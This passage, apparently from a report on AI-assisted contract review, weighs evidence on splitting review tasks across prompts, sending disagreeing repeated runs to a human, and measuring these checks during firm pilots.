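The evidence on splitting tasks is mixed. The pipeline that Palacios and colleagues tested did worse than a single request, but it had models check one another's work, which is different from dividing a contract review into extraction and judgement. The result is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether dividing a review helps. A firm should compare its divided version with a single prompt before assuming the divided one is better.

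Sending answers to a person when repeated runs disagree would help with some models and not others. In the contract test by Zhang and colleagues, this rule would have sent none of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to a person and so caught none of its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answers more often and repeated fewer mistakes, so the rule would have sent more of its answers to a person and missed fewer mistakes. Even then, the benefit depends on whether the person resolves the disagreement correctly. Volunteers in the reader experiments mostly could not tell which of two conflicting answers was right, but they could not call the client's engineers to check, as a professional might.

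Firms may already be producing some of the missing evidence. The FRC notes that when a few teams pilot a tool for their firm, they often also carry out the traditional procedure in full. If they did the traditional work first, without seeing the tool's answers, the firm could count how many misstatements a single run would have missed and how many of those the five-run check would have caught. It could also count the hours reviewers spent on splits that turned out not to matter.
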